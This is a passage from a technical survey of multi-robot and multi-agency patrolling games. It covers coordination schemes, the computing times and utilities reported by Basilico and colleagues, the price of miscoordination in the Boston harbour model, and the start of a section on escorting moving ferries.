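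Routes that depend on less memory were harder to compute. Sless Lin and colleagues tried a version of the general patrolling program in which each move depends only on the last few positions. With five robots, 30 segments and at most ten steps of respreading, it needed more than 50 million variables, and the solvers failed. Whole routes avoid this problem because a computer can work out in advance which attacks each route catches, leaving only the routes' probabilities to solve for.

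The problem is still not linear, because the robots draw their routes independently. If two robots visit a segment with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one does is a + b − ab, which multiplies two unknowns. Drawing the routes jointly would remove the product for a given duration, but each combination of routes would then need its own probability. With 3,355 routes each, two robots have about 11 million combinations and three have about 38 billion. Independent draws keep the list of probabilities short, but they leave no guarantee that the solver has found the best strategy.

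Sless Lin and colleagues solved ten settings, with three to eight robots and up to 84 segments. Their benchmark was the guarantee that the reduced team has once it is back in step. No respreading can do better, because the accomplice can always wait until the respreading is over. The solved strategies guaranteed nothing when the available durations left some weak moment uncovered. Once the durations covered every moment, the guarantee jumped to more than 70 per cent of the benchmark, and adding longer durations raised it to between 88 and 98 per cent. The solver may have missed better strategies, but they could add at most 12 per cent of the benchmark.

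The shortest duration received the highest probability in these solutions, even though it leaves the robots no choice of route. It returns the team to its normal patrol soonest, and occasionally using a longer respreading is enough to stop the accomplice from relying on the shortest one. Losing the robot does more damage than the respreading. In the 84-segment example, going from seven robots to six cuts the normal guarantee from 0.15 to 0.05, and no respreading plan can recover that loss.

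## Two robots on an arbitrary map: five degrees of coordination

On a closed fence, every stretch between two robots looks the same, so one coin flip can decide the move for the whole team. Most buildings have dead ends, junctions and rooms of different value, so a team that always moves in step can do worse than one whose robots move differently. In *Asynchronous Multi-Robot Patrolling Against Intrusions in Arbitrary Topologies*, Basilico, Gatti and Villa (2010) extended the one-robot patrolling game to teams on any map. They worked out how many robots a map needs, described five ways of coordinating them, and measured how long each took to compute and how well it protected the map.

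The rules are the same as in the one-robot game, except that the intruder sees the whole configuration and any of the robots can catch it. Basilico and colleagues again compute maxmin strategies on the grounds that both sides rank the targets in the same order. The example of the two houses showed that this condition is too weak to justify doing so.

### How many robots a map needs

A target is *exposed* when no robot is close enough to reach it within its penetration time. An intruder who attacks it then is certain to succeed. The smallest useful team is therefore the smallest that can patrol all the targets without ever exposing any.

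Basilico and colleagues find its size by working out which targets a single robot can look after. They list the paths between each pair of targets and keep those no longer than either target's penetration time. They then label each path with all the targets a robot can still reach in time from every point along it.

The labels matter when two targets have more than one path between them. Suppose targets A and B each have a penetration time of four, and target C, two steps from each of them, has a penetration time of two. A corridor of three steps joins A and B directly, but a robot one step along it is three steps from C, too far to protect it. The path through C takes four steps but leaves no target exposed. A robot that guards only A and B should therefore use the corridor, while one that guards all three has to go through C.

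A *labelled clique* is a set of targets, with one path chosen for each pair, in which every target appears in the label of every chosen path. One robot can protect such a set alone. If R labelled cliques together include every target, R robots can take one clique each and leave no target exposed. According to Basilico and colleagues, the smallest such R is also the smallest number of robots that can protect every target without coordination.

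Their algorithm lists every labelled clique that can't be enlarged, then solves a small integer program to pick the fewest that together cover every target. The problem is NP-hard, but in 2010 the algorithm took under two seconds on each of 100 random cases with 3 to 15 targets. Computing the patrol takes far longer.

Coordination can sometimes reduce the number of robots needed. Suppose six targets form a ring, one step apart, and an attack lasts one step. A robot that moves between two neighbouring targets can keep both within reach, but not a third, so three robots are needed without coordination. A robot that never moved would be within reach of three targets, but that helps only if an alarm tells it when to go. With coordination, two robots are enough. They start opposite each other, and at each step they both move clockwise, both move anticlockwise or both stay, with probability 1/3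 for each option. Every target is then always within one step of a robot, and the team catches every attack with probability 1/3. No pair of robots can do better, because they visit at most two of the six targets per step. If the two robots chose their moves independently, they would sooner or later be side by side, leaving two targets out of reach.

The saving grows with the penetration time d. A long ring needs one robot for every d + 1 targets if the robots are uncoordinated, and one for every 2d + 1 if they move in step and lose no time turning.

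### Choosing the moves and dividing the map

Basilico and colleagues classify team strategies along two dimensions. The first is whether the defender chooses the robots' moves jointly, independently or separately, in the senses defined at the start. (They call the last two "disjointed" and "separated".) The second is how the defender divides the map. The defender can let each robot go anywhere, keep it to a labelled clique that can't be enlarged, or keep it to an area that shares no target with any other robot's area. With cliques, neighbouring areas can overlap.

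In their example with five targets, numbered 1, 7, 8, 10 and 17, two robots are enough. With overlapping areas, one robot guards targets 1, 8 and 10, and the other guards 7, 8 and 17. With separate areas, the first robot has to guard target 8, because every trip between 1 and 10 passes through it.

Of the nine possible combinations, they study five:

| | Whole map | Overlapping areas | Separate areas |
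|---|---|---|---|
| Joint strategy | D1 | D2 | – |
| Independent strategies | – | D3 | – |
| Separate strategies | – | D4 | D5 |

They leave out independent and separate strategies over the whole map because, in a team of the minimum size, two robots that move freely can end up in the same clique and leave the targets in another unprotected. They leave out joint and independent strategies over separate areas because, they argue, robots that share no targets have nothing to coordinate. That argument fails for robots without memory, as an example below shows.

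### The program over configurations

D1 uses the one-robot program with configurations in place of positions. The unknowns are the probabilities $\alpha_{c,c'}$ that a team in configuration $c$ moves to configuration $c'$ on the next step. Each probability is zero unless every robot can make its part of the move.

Let $C_{-w}$ be the set of configurations in which no robot is at target w. The chance that the team goes from c to c′ in h steps without visiting w builds up as it does for one robot:

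$$\gamma^{1,w}_{c,c'}=\alpha_{c,c'},\qquad \gamma^{h,w}_{c,c'}=\sum_{x\in C_{-w}}\gamma^{h-1,w}_{c,x}\,\alpha_{x,c'}\qquad (c'\in C_{-w})$$

The chance of catching an intruder who attacks w when the team is in configuration c is

$$P(c,w)=1-\sum_{c'\in C_{-w}}\gamma^{d(w),w}_{c,c'}$$

If the targets are worth V in total and w is worth v(w), the program is

$$\text{maximise } u\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\le V-v(w)\,\bigl(1-P(c,w)\bigr)\quad\text{for every } c \text{ and } w$$

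The right-hand side is the total value minus the expected loss from that attack, so u is the value the team preserves against the worst attack. The constraint should apply only to configurations that the team can enter. If it also applied to configurations that expose a target, P would be zero there, and u could be no higher than if that target were unguarded. Basilico and colleagues avoid this by restricting the robots to paths that never expose a target.

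The paper gives the size of a joint strategy for R robots on a map of n vertices as O(n^R), but this counts only the configurations, and there can be as many as n^(2R) transitions between configurations. Its formula for independent strategies, O(Rn²), does count transitions, so comparing the two formulas for two robots would wrongly suggest that a joint strategy is no larger than a pair of independent ones. On a map of 23 vertices, a joint strategy for two robots has 529 configurations and up to 279,841 transitions, whereas two independent strategies have at most 1,058 transitions in total.

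### Independent and separate robots

For D3, each robot r has its own move probabilities and its own recursion, and the program combines the robots only when it computes the chance of catching the intruder:

$$P(c,w)=1-\prod_{r\in R_w}\;\sum_{j\neq w}\gamma^{d(w),w}_{r,\,c_r,\,j}$$

Here $R_w$ is the set of robots whose area includes w, and $c_r$ is the position of robot r. The sum is the chance that one robot misses the target, and the product is the chance that they all miss it. If two robots would each miss with probability 0.4, the intruder gets through with probability 0.16. For a target that only one robot guards, the other robot's position makes no difference, so there are fewer cases to check. John and colleagues used the same product in RoSSO in 2023.

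Multiplying the robots' miss probabilities is correct only if they choose their moves independently. A joint strategy can do better by sending one robot to the target whenever the other stays away. If each robot misses with probability 0.4, this could in principle reduce the chance that both miss from 0.16 to zero.

For D4 and D5, the defender solves the one-robot program once for each area. In D5, each target belongs to only one robot, so the team's guarantee is the lowest of the robots' own guarantees. The defender tries every way of dividing the map and keeps the best. In D4, each one-robot program leaves out the other robot's visits to shared targets, so the defender must then combine the finished strategies and find the intruder's best response to both. Basilico and colleagues label this extra step D5, but it makes sense only where robots share targets, so they seem to have swapped the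 two labels.

### Times and utilities

Basilico and colleagues tested the five combinations on five settings, each a map that needs two robots. For each setting they generated ten instances with random target values and penetration times, and solved them on a computer with 4 GB of memory. The average computing times were:

| Setting | Vertices | Targets | Penetration times | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
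|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 2–3 | 18.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.01 s | < 0.01 s | < 0.01 s |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 4–5 | 1 h 1 min | 29 min | 2.95 s | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 4–6 | 1 h 20 min | 2 min 49 s | 0.28 s | 0.12 s | 0.30 s |
| 4 | 17 | 4 | 6–9 | out of memory | out of memory | 8.54 s | 1.50 s | 4.21 s |
| 5 | 23 | 8 | 6–9 | out of memory | out of memory | 284.6 s | 12.42 s | 36.64 s |
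| Mean of 1–3 | | | | 47 min | 11 min | 1.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.12 s |

The times for D5 are totals over all the possible divisions of the map, of which there were two in setting 1 and four in each of the others. The average utilities were:

| Setting | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
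| 4 | – | – | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Mean of 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The means in the last rows are recalculated from the first three settings, which all five methods solved. The averages printed by Basilico and colleagues cover only the three easiest settings for D1 and D2, but all five for the other methods. They also do not match the rows above them. For example, the printed average time for D1 is one hour, and the average utility for D4 is 0.26, although its five rows average 0.33.

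The utility scale is also a problem. Basilico and colleagues define utility as the value that the team preserves, scaled so that catching the intruder is worth 1. The team loses only one target in a break-in, so with eight targets of random value it should keep well over 0.15, the figure for D4 in setting 5, even with no defense. They must have rescaled the utilities without explaining how. A utility of 1.00 still means that the team catches every intruder, and the ranking of the methods should still hold, but a ratio such as "D1 is twice as good as D5" may not mean much.

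In every setting, joint strategies rank first, followed by independent strategies, separate areas, and overlapping areas without coordination. Joint strategies take much longer to compute. On the three smallest settings, D1 took about 2,600 times as long as D3. Keeping the robots to overlapping areas (D2) saved most of that time without lowering the utility in settings 1 and 3. In setting 2, it lowered the utility to 0.65. Either the perfect patrol there requires robots to trade places, or the solver stopped at a strategy that was only locally best.

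The number of vertices is a poor predictor of difficulty. Setting 3 has more vertices than setting 2 but one fewer target, and both D2 and D3 solved it about ten times faster.

### A partner's position as memory

D1 reached 1.00 in all three settings it could solve, so a perfect patrol existed in each. Coordination is one reason the other methods fell short of 1.00. Another is that a joint strategy gives the robots a kind of memory.

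In the earlier example, a robot guards targets A and B from a middle point X, and every penetration time is four. Suppose a second robot has its own copy of this map, with targets C and D on either side of a middle point Y. The areas are separate, so by Basilico and colleagues' argument the robots have nothing to coordinate.

A robot that plans alone and has no memory can do no better than pick a side at random each time it reaches the middle. Within any four steps it gets two chances to pick the side under attack, so it catches the intruder with probability 3/4. (In the version of the example by Kůr, Musil and Řehák, the intruder also sees which way the robot has just set off, which lowers the figure to 1/2.)

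With a joint strategy, the team can repeat a cycle of four configurations: (A, Y), (X, D), (B, Y), (X, C). When the first robot is at X, it goes next to B if its partner is at D, and to A if its partner is at C. When the second robot is at Y, it uses the first robot's position in the same way to choose between C and D. The team visits each target every four steps, so every attack fails. If the team starts in any other configuration, one robot, or both if needed, can wait for a step until they fall into the cycle.

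Joint moves over separate areas therefore raise the detection probability here from 0.75 to 1, but the experiment didn't test this combination. One bit of memory per robot would achieve the same with much less computation. None of the robots in the experiment had any memory, so D1's lead over D3, D4 and D5 combines the benefits of coordination and memory, and the results don't show how much each contributes. If memory accounts for most of the lead, separate robots with a little memory could come close to D1 in a fraction of the time.

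### Why overlapping areas did worse than separate ones

D4 did worse than D5, although robots with overlapping areas can visit more targets. In every test, even the worst division of the map into separate areas beat the overlapping ones.

A map with four doors shows why. The two middle doors are one step from each other and from both end doors, the end doors are two steps apart, and an attack lasts one step. The minimum team is two robots. With overlapping areas, each robot guards one end door and both middle doors. Each robot plans alone and chooses each of its three doors with probability 1/3. The middle doors then have a detection probability of 5/9, but the end doors have only 1/3, so the intruder attacks one of them. With separate areas, each robot guards one end door and one middle door, and every door has a detection probability of 1/2.

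In a team of the minimum size, each robot has at least one target that no other robot visits, because otherwise the team could do without it. Every visit to a shared target leaves less time for these unshared ones. A robot that plans alone doesn't account for its partner's visits to the shared targets, so it spends too much time there.

Extra robots can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example with three doors, where one robot is within reach of them all, two robots with separate strategies catch the intruder with probability 5/9, but they guarantee only 1/2 if they split the doors two and one. Basilico and colleagues tested only teams of the minimum size, so their ranking of D4 and D5 may not apply to larger teams.

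### Larger maps and larger teams

The program for D1 ran out of memory partly because its formulation uses a separate variable $\gamma$ for each combination of starting configuration, final configuration, target and step. With penetration times in the middle of their range, that makes about 365,000 variables in setting 3, 2.2 million in setting 4 and 15 million in setting 5. D3 needs at most about 61,000 in setting 5.

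Most of those variables are unnecessary. Duan, Paccagnan and Bullo used a shorter recursion for one robot that omits the end point. Applying it to configurations would reduce the 15 million variables in setting 5 to about 32,000. With this and a modern gradient-based solver, an ordinary laptop should be able to compute a joint strategy for two robots on 23 vertices, though with no guarantee that it is the best one. The problem still grows with the number of robots, since four robots on the same map have 279,841 configurations.

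D3 and D5, by contrast, ran faster on average with three or four robots than with two, when Basilico and colleagues modified the three smallest settings to require the larger teams. Each robot then had a smaller part of the map, and the running time of these methods depends mainly on the size of the largest part. Running time rises steeply with size. In the 2009 one-robot tests of Basilico and colleagues, the strictly opposed program took 6 seconds on a figure-of-eight map with 13 vertices and 4 minutes 45 seconds on one with 20.

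The result is encouraging, but it comes from adding robots to a map of fixed size. If the map grows along with the team, each robot's area stays as large as before and the saving disappears. The paper also doesn't report how the settings were modified. If the penetration times were shortened, that alone would have made the programs smaller.

Another difficulty with D5 is the number of ways to divide the map. With at most four divisions, the defender could try them all. A large map may have far too many to try, and D5 can then take much longer than D3. Basilico and colleagues left the search for a good division to future work.

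### Later work on dividing the map

The alternative to dividing a map is to send all the robots around one tour. According to Agmon and colleagues, Chevaleyre compared the two approaches in 2004 for patrols without an intruder. In 2023, John and colleagues still named these two options as the usual ways to avoid the growth in the number of configurations. They added that real robots have trouble staying evenly spaced along a tour.

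Alvarenga, Basilico and Carpin (2020), in *Multirobot Patrolling Against Adaptive Opponents with Limited Information*, compared divided maps with random patrols in which every robot roams the whole map. Diaz Alvarenga (2024), in *On Patrolling Security Games, Modeling Agents, and Computing Viable Strategies*, describes the methods and results in detail. The division aims for compact areas by minimising the largest sum of travel times within any area. An exact integer program computes the division with a time limit of 30 minutes. A faster heuristic merges neighbouring vertices until the map is small, divides the small map, and then undoes the merging.

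The tests used 5 or 10 robots on maps of 30 to 60 targets. The intruders were much weaker than the one in the patrolling game. Each watched a single target, recorded when robots arrived, predicted the next gap between visits, and attacked if that gap looked long enough. One type predicted the average of past gaps, and another looked for a similar past sequence.

With five robots, the roaming patrols intercepted a slightly smaller share of attacks than the divided ones. Intruders also attempted fewer attacks when the map was divided, and this difference was clearer. With ten robots, the exact division seemed to intercept a smaller share of the averaging intruder's attacks than the others did. But it also provoked fewer attacks, and the share intercepted doesn't account for attacks that never happen. Diaz Alvarenga also calculated how often the gap between visits exceeds the time an attack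 needs, weighted by the target's value. This measure doesn't depend on how the intruder makes predictions, and it showed that the exact division protected valuable targets best.

Roaming robots lose time when they visit the same places at once. If 30 targets are equally important and travel takes no extra time, five robots that each patrol their own six targets can visit each target every six steps on average. If all five roam at random over the 30 targets, the average gap between visits is 6.4 steps. For ten robots, the average gaps are 3 and 3.5 steps, so the loss grows with the size of the team. In practice, dividing the map also shortens the trips. Its main weakness is that an area has no guard if its robot breaks down, whereas roaming robots still cover everything.

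Diaz Alvarenga, Basilico and Carpin, in *Combining Coordination and Independent Coverage in MultiRobot Graph Patrolling*, propose a compromise in which the robots share only the most important part of the map. Every robot tours a common core, then its own private area, and then returns to the core. The robots adjust their speeds so that all m of them take the same time T for a full round, and they space out their arrivals at the core evenly. A private target then waits T between visits, and a core target only T/m. If the most valuable core target is worth $A_c$ and the most valuable private one $A_p$, the aim is to minimise

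$$\max\left\{\frac{A_c\,T}{m},\;A_p\,T\right\}$$

The two terms are equal when the most valuable core target is worth m times as much as the most valuable private one. Sharing therefore suits maps where a few targets are far more valuable than the rest. Overlap hurt in D4, where the robots visited shared targets without regard to each other, but it helps here because they coordinate the timing of those visits.

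Choosing the best core is NP-hard, since with one robot it becomes the travelling salesman problem. In simulations, Diaz Alvarenga and colleagues found that their methods beat both a single shared tour and fully separate areas in most cases. Bassot, Basilico and Carpin study maps already divided into a core and a periphery. Both projects minimise the time between visits and do not model an intruder, so their fixed routes are as predictable as any other timetable.

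## Boats from two agencies in Boston harbour: the cost of acting independently

In the two-robot experiment, joint strategies did best in every setting the solver could handle, but part of their lead may have come from using a partner's position as memory. Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues (2013), in *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, isolate the value of coordination in a simpler game, where the patrollers belong to different agencies. They note that at major ports such as New York, the US Coast Guard and several police departments each schedule their own boats, without a central schedule. The agencies share a goal, so in theory they could pool their boats. Jiang and colleagues measure how much the agencies lose by not doing so.

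In their game, each patroller picks a schedule, which is a set of targets it can cover on one patrol. The intruder attacks one target, knowing the probability that each target is covered but not which schedules were drawn for the day. The defender's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether at least one patroller covers it, so a second patroller at the same target adds nothing. Nobody moves during an attack, so memory doesn't help, and any advantage of a joint strategy comes only from coordination.

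### Two boats and three targets

Their first example is a more restricted version of the earlier one with two robots and three doors. Boat 1 can cover target A or B, and boat 2 can cover B or C. The defender gets 1 if a boat covers the attacked target and 0 otherwise, and the intruder gets the reverse.

The restriction changes neither of the earlier results. The best joint strategy still covers each target with probability 2/3, and the best independent strategies still cover each with probability 0.618. In the independent case, each boat goes to its own outer target with probability 0.618 and to B otherwise. Other probabilities do not help, because if A and C are both covered with probability above 0.618, B is unguarded with probability above 0.382, so its coverage falls below 0.618.

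The whole loss comes from both boats visiting the same target. Both go to B with probability 0.382², or about 0.146, so on average they cover 1.854 targets instead of two. Divided equally among the three targets, this gives each a 0.618 probability of being covered.

### The price of miscoordination

Jiang and colleagues define the *price of miscoordination* as the defender's payoff under the best joint strategy divided by its payoff under the best independent strategies. They first shift all payoffs so that the worst possible outcome is worth zero, because a ratio of negative payoffs would mean little. In the example, the ratio is about 1.079. For a class of games, the price of miscoordination is the largest value this ratio can reach or approach.

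The agencies in this comparison still cooperate closely. They choose their probabilities together, and only the draws are separate.

For identical targets, the price is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The proof copies each patroller's own probabilities out of the best joint strategy. Suppose that this strategy covers some target with probability s, and that patroller i covers it with probability $c_i$. The $c_i$ add up to at least s, and to more if two patrollers sometimes cover the target at once. If each patroller keeps its probabilities but draws alone, the chance that at least one covers the target is

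$$1-\prod_i(1-c_i)\;\ge\;1-e^{-s}\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac1e\right)s$$

The first step uses 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). The second step holds because (1 − e^(−s))/s falls as s rises, and s is at most 1. Every target therefore keeps at least 63 per cent of its coverage, and the best independent strategies do at least as well as this copy. In the three-target example, copying leaves A and C at 2/3 and lowers B to 5/9 (0.556). Choosing new probabilities raises the minimum to 0.618.

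With few patrollers, the bound is tighter. For d patrollers, the copy keeps at least 1 − (1 − 1/d)^d of the coverage, the same fraction that Ben-Ameur and colleagues guarantee for monitoring robots. Coordinated coverage is therefore at most 4/3 times independent coverage for two patrollers and 1.42 times for three. *Mechanism Design via Correlation Gap* (2010) derives the same convergence to e/(e − 1) for auctions. According to *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026), the limit holds for every monotone submodular function. In patrol terms, this means any measure of success that an extra patroller never lowers, and raises by less when others are already there.

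Jiang and colleagues state the bound for identical targets, but the argument also works for targets of different value if the intruder's gain is always the defender's loss. Copying keeps at least 63 per cent of the coverage at every target, and therefore at least 63 per cent of the defender's payoff there, even at the worst target.

### A line of patrollers

Jiang and colleagues extend the three-target example to show that the price can reach 4/3 even when the targets are identical. They place d patrollers along a line of d + 1 targets, and each patroller can cover the target on its left or the one on its right. A joint strategy picks one target at random to leave unguarded. Patrollers to the left of that target cover the target on their left, and those to the right cover the one on their right. This covers each target with probability d/(d + 1), which approaches 1 as the line grows.

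Independent patrollers cannot agree on where to leave the gap, and they always leave some target with a coverage probability below 3/4. Suppose every target had at least 3/4. Only the first patroller can reach the first target, so it must be there at least half the time, and it is at the second target at most half the time. The second patroller must then cover the second target at least half the time, because otherwise that target's coverage would be below 1 − ½ × ½ = 3/4. The same reasoning applies to each patroller in turn, so the last patroller covers the last target at most half the time. No other patroller can reach that target, so its coverage is at most 1/2, which contradicts the assumption.

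Solving this chain with equal coverage at every target gives the exact best value for independent patrollers:

$$1-\frac{1}{4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{d+3}\right)}$$

The figures below are new calculations from this formula.

| Patrollers | Joint coverage | Best independent coverage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.618 | 1.079 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 1.125 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.707 | 1.179 |
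| 10 | 0.909 | 0.735 | 1.237 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.750 | 1.321 |

The ratio approaches 4/3 slowly, so a team of realistic size loses much less on such a line. For identical targets in general, the worst case lies between 4/3 and 1.58. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) still gives these two bounds. It also describes independent patrollers as equivalent to a single planner who assigns the boats one at a time and forgets each assignment before making the next.

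### When the loss has no limit

The loss from acting independently has no upper limit if the two sides' payoffs are not strictly opposed. In an example with the same two boats and three targets, an attack on B now gives the defender its worst payoff, 0, whether or not a boat is there. An attack on A or C gives the defender x if a boat covers the target and 1 if not. The intruder gets 0 from a guarded target, 1 from an unguarded A or C, and a very large payoff z from an unguarded B.

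To deter an attack on B, the defender must keep a boat there almost all the time. Under a joint strategy, a coin toss decides which boat goes to B, and the other boat goes to its outer target. A and C each have a boat half the time, so the defender's payoff is (1 + x)/2. Independent boats can guarantee that B is guarded only if one of them stays there permanently. The intruder then attacks that boat's unguarded outer target, and the defender gets 1. The ratio of the joint payoff to the independent payoff is therefore (1 + x)/2, which grows without limit as x does.

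The ratio is large only when z is very large. If the intruder values B at 100 times A or C, independent boats can each spend about 9.5 per cent of their time at the outer targets before B becomes the intruder's better choice. The joint strategy covers each outer target about half the time, so the ratio stays below 5.3, no matter how large x is.

In other team games, acting independently can cause a large loss even when the payoffs are strictly opposed. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Dicey Games*, describe three players who each choose heads or tails and win only if they all match an opponent's choice. They win with probability 1/2 if they share a source of randomness and 1/8 if they do not, a ratio of 4. With R players and m options each, the ratio can reach m^(R−1). Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, prove that it cannot be higher in any such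 team game. Patrollers avoid this exponential loss because only one of them needs to be at the right target.

*Dicey Games* also analyses cases between joint and independent strategies. If only two of the three players share a source of randomness, the team wins with probability 1/4. If each pair shares its own source but no source is common to all three, the best strategy wins with probability 0.278. Three agencies with only bilateral agreements would be in a similar position to this last case.

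Independent strategies are weaker than joint ones, but the best independent strategy is harder to find than the best joint one. Basilico, Celli and colleagues note that linear programming finds the best joint strategy, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. For independent strategies, the unknown probabilities are multiplied together, as they were in the patrolling program, and finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for a team of fixed size.

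### One agency after another

Agencies that schedule their own boats may not plan together, so Jiang and colleagues also consider agencies that commit to strategies in turn. The first agency chooses the strategy that would be best if it were alone. Each later agency chooses the best strategy given the earlier agencies' choices, but ignores the agencies still to come. The *price of sequential commitment* is the payoff from the best joint strategy divided by the payoff from committing in turn. It is calculated separately for the best and worst orders of agencies.

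This price can be unlimited even for identical targets. Suppose a harbour has k targets on its north shore and k on its south shore. On one patrol, Boat 1 can cover either the whole north shore or a single target on the south shore. Boat 2 can cover either the whole south shore or a single target on the north shore. If Boat 1 always covers the north shore and Boat 2 the south, they guard every target.

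Boat 1's agency, planning as if it were alone, has to protect the south shore as well as the north. Its best strategy is to choose with equal probability among k + 1 patrols, one covering the whole north shore and one for each southern target. This covers every target with probability 1/(k + 1). Boat 2's agency then finds all the targets equally safe, so it chooses in the same way among one patrol covering the whole south shore and one for each northern target. Together the boats cover each target with probability below 2/(k + 1). With nine targets on each shore, that probability is 0.19, compared with 1 if the agencies coordinated.

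The price of miscoordination in this harbour is 1, because the perfect plan needs no randomness and the agencies could follow it without sharing random draws. They still do worse by acting independently because the first agency takes on work that the second could do better. Letting the second agency see the first one's draws would not fix this, since boat 1 would still spend most of its patrols on single southern targets.

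The loss cannot grow faster than this if the targets are identical and every patroller can cover every target on some patrol. If a patroller covers at most k of n targets at once, d patrollers with a joint strategy can guarantee each target a coverage probability of at most dk/n or 1, whichever is smaller. If they plan in turn, each patroller covers every target with probability at least 1/n, so together they cover each target with probability at least 1 − e^(−d/n). The joint guarantee is therefore at most k × e/(e − 1), or about 1.58k, times the guarantee from planning in turn.

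Unless every patroller can cover every target, an agency that plans first may see no reason to patrol. In the three-target example, boat 1 cannot reach C. If boat 1 were alone, the intruder would attack C whatever the boat did, so staying in port would look as good as any patrol.

Jiang and colleagues think the price of sequential commitment is closer to reality than the price of miscoordination, and may even be optimistic. But it seems too pessimistic to assume that an agency ignores those that plan after it. A police department that knows the Coast Guard patrols the south shore has an obvious reason to stay on the north shore, even if it never sees the Coast Guard's schedule.

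### The harbour simulation

Jiang and colleagues estimated typical losses using the map of the port of Boston, where the Coast Guard was already scheduling patrols with the game-theoretic system that Shieh, An and colleagues describe in *PROTECT*. In the simulation, two agencies have one boat each. A boat leaves its home base, spends two time units checking each target it visits, and has to return within a limit, which ranged from 14 to 28 time units. Jiang and colleagues did not try more than two boats because the best independent strategies were so slow to compute.

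They drew the payoffs at random in two ways. In the first, the targets are similar. The defender gets 20 to 39 if a boat covers the attacked target and 0 to 9 if not, while the intruder gets 0 to 9 if the target is covered and 20 to 39 if not. The second resembles the example with no limit. The intruder values the targets that both boats can readily cover at 30 to 59 when they are unguarded, and the others at 1 to 5. If the intruder attacks one of these high-value targets, the defender gets at most 10 even if a boat is there.

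The table gives the highest average ratio over all patrol lengths, with 100 random trials for each length.

| | Similar targets | Prized shared targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best independent strategies | 1.038 | 1.434 |
| Commitment in the worst order | 1.749 | 3.347 |

Independent boats keep about 96 per cent of the joint payoff at a ratio of 1.038 and about 70 per cent at 1.434. Under the worst order of commitment, they keep about 57 per cent when targets are similar and 30 per cent when some are prized. The average ratio of 1.434 is above 4/3, the maximum for two patrollers in a strictly opposed game, so the mismatch between the two sides' payoffs must account for some of the loss.

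Most of the avoidable loss comes from failing to plan together. When the targets are similar, agencies that agree on their probabilities but draw their patrols separately lose almost nothing. Drawing together becomes worthwhile when an intruder badly wants a few targets that both boats can reach. Even then, the agencies would not have to talk every day, because once they had agreed on a joint strategy, they could coordinate the draws with a shared random seed, like the one for robots on a fence.

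On this map, the defender also usually did better when one particular agency planned first. Always using that order avoided the worst losses.

The worst-case theory suggests that the loss when agencies commit in turn should keep growing as boats cover more targets per patrol. In the simulation, the losses rose and then fell. On short patrols, the two boats have few targets in common, so there is little to coordinate. Longer patrols overlap more, and the losses grow. Eventually the patrols are long enough for a joint strategy to protect every target all the time. Its payoff can then rise no further, while uncoordinated boats continue to improve as patrols lengthen, so the loss shrinks. The theoretical example has no such ceiling because targets are added as the patrols get longer, whereas the number of targets in the harbour is fixed.

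Jiang and colleagues conclude that agencies at critical sites need to coordinate more. They also doubt that organisations as independent as the New York Police Department and the Coast Guard would let a common scheduler direct their boats, and they do not settle what looser arrangement would recover most of the loss from acting independently.

### Agencies with different interests

Agencies that value targets differently also need a reason to follow a common plan. Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, show that no coordination scheme can have all the basic properties they want, including giving agencies a reason to report their preferences truthfully and to carry out the plan. Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, show that there may be no stable outcome when each agency plans for itself.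 However, they prove that a stable outcome exists for two agencies whose patrols may skip targets, and they compute it in polynomial time. Zhang (2025), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, proves that treating different interests as identical can reduce a team's payoff by an unlimited amount. He proposes joint strategies from which no member gains by deviating, and finds the best one by linear programming if each member's incentives are proportional to the team's.

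### An intruder who watches the boats

In the harbour model, a target counts as covered if a boat checks it at any time during the patrol, and the intruder chooses a target without seeing where the boats are. A real intruder could wait for a boat to leave. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019), one patroller moves between a centre and several outer locations, and the attacker uses her absence to decide when to attack. If the attack lasts two periods, the attacker's best plan is to pick an outer location at random and start in the second period that she is away.

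The limit of 1.58 no longer holds against an intruder who can see the patrollers. On the earlier ring of six targets, two coordinated robots catch each attack with probability 1/3, but independent robots cannot guarantee any chance of catching an intruder who waits for the right moment.

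## Patrol boats protecting moving ferries: step probabilities in place of whole routes

Unlike a target in the Boston model, a moving ferry is safe only if a boat is nearby at the moment of attack. *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) computes joint strategies for boats that escort ferries. The number of unknowns in its method grows only in proportion to the length of the patrol, but still exponentially with the number of boats.

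### The game

The ferries travel between two terminals on a public schedule. The intruder, who might be in a small boat packed with explosives, chooses one ferry and one moment to attack. A patrol boat can intervene if it is within a fixed distance of the ferry at that moment. One boat in range stops the attack with probability $C_1$, and two boats stop it with probability $C_2$, which is at least as high. If an attack on ferry q at time t succeeds, the intruder gains $U_q(t)$ and the defender loses the same amount. This value can change during the crossing, for example if an attack does more damage near the shore.

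The model assumes that the intruder knows the defender's probabilities but fixes its plan in advance, without watching the boats on the day. It depends on this assumption because an attack is over in an instant. An intruder who could see the boats would wait until some ferry had none nearby and be sure to succeed. Fang and colleagues argue that attackers have limited resources too, and that a plan that depends on live observation is difficult and risky.

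The grid has M time points and N positions along the line between the terminals. A boat is at one of these positions at each time point and travels at constant speed in between, within its speed limit. The intruder can attack at any moment, including between time points.

### One boat

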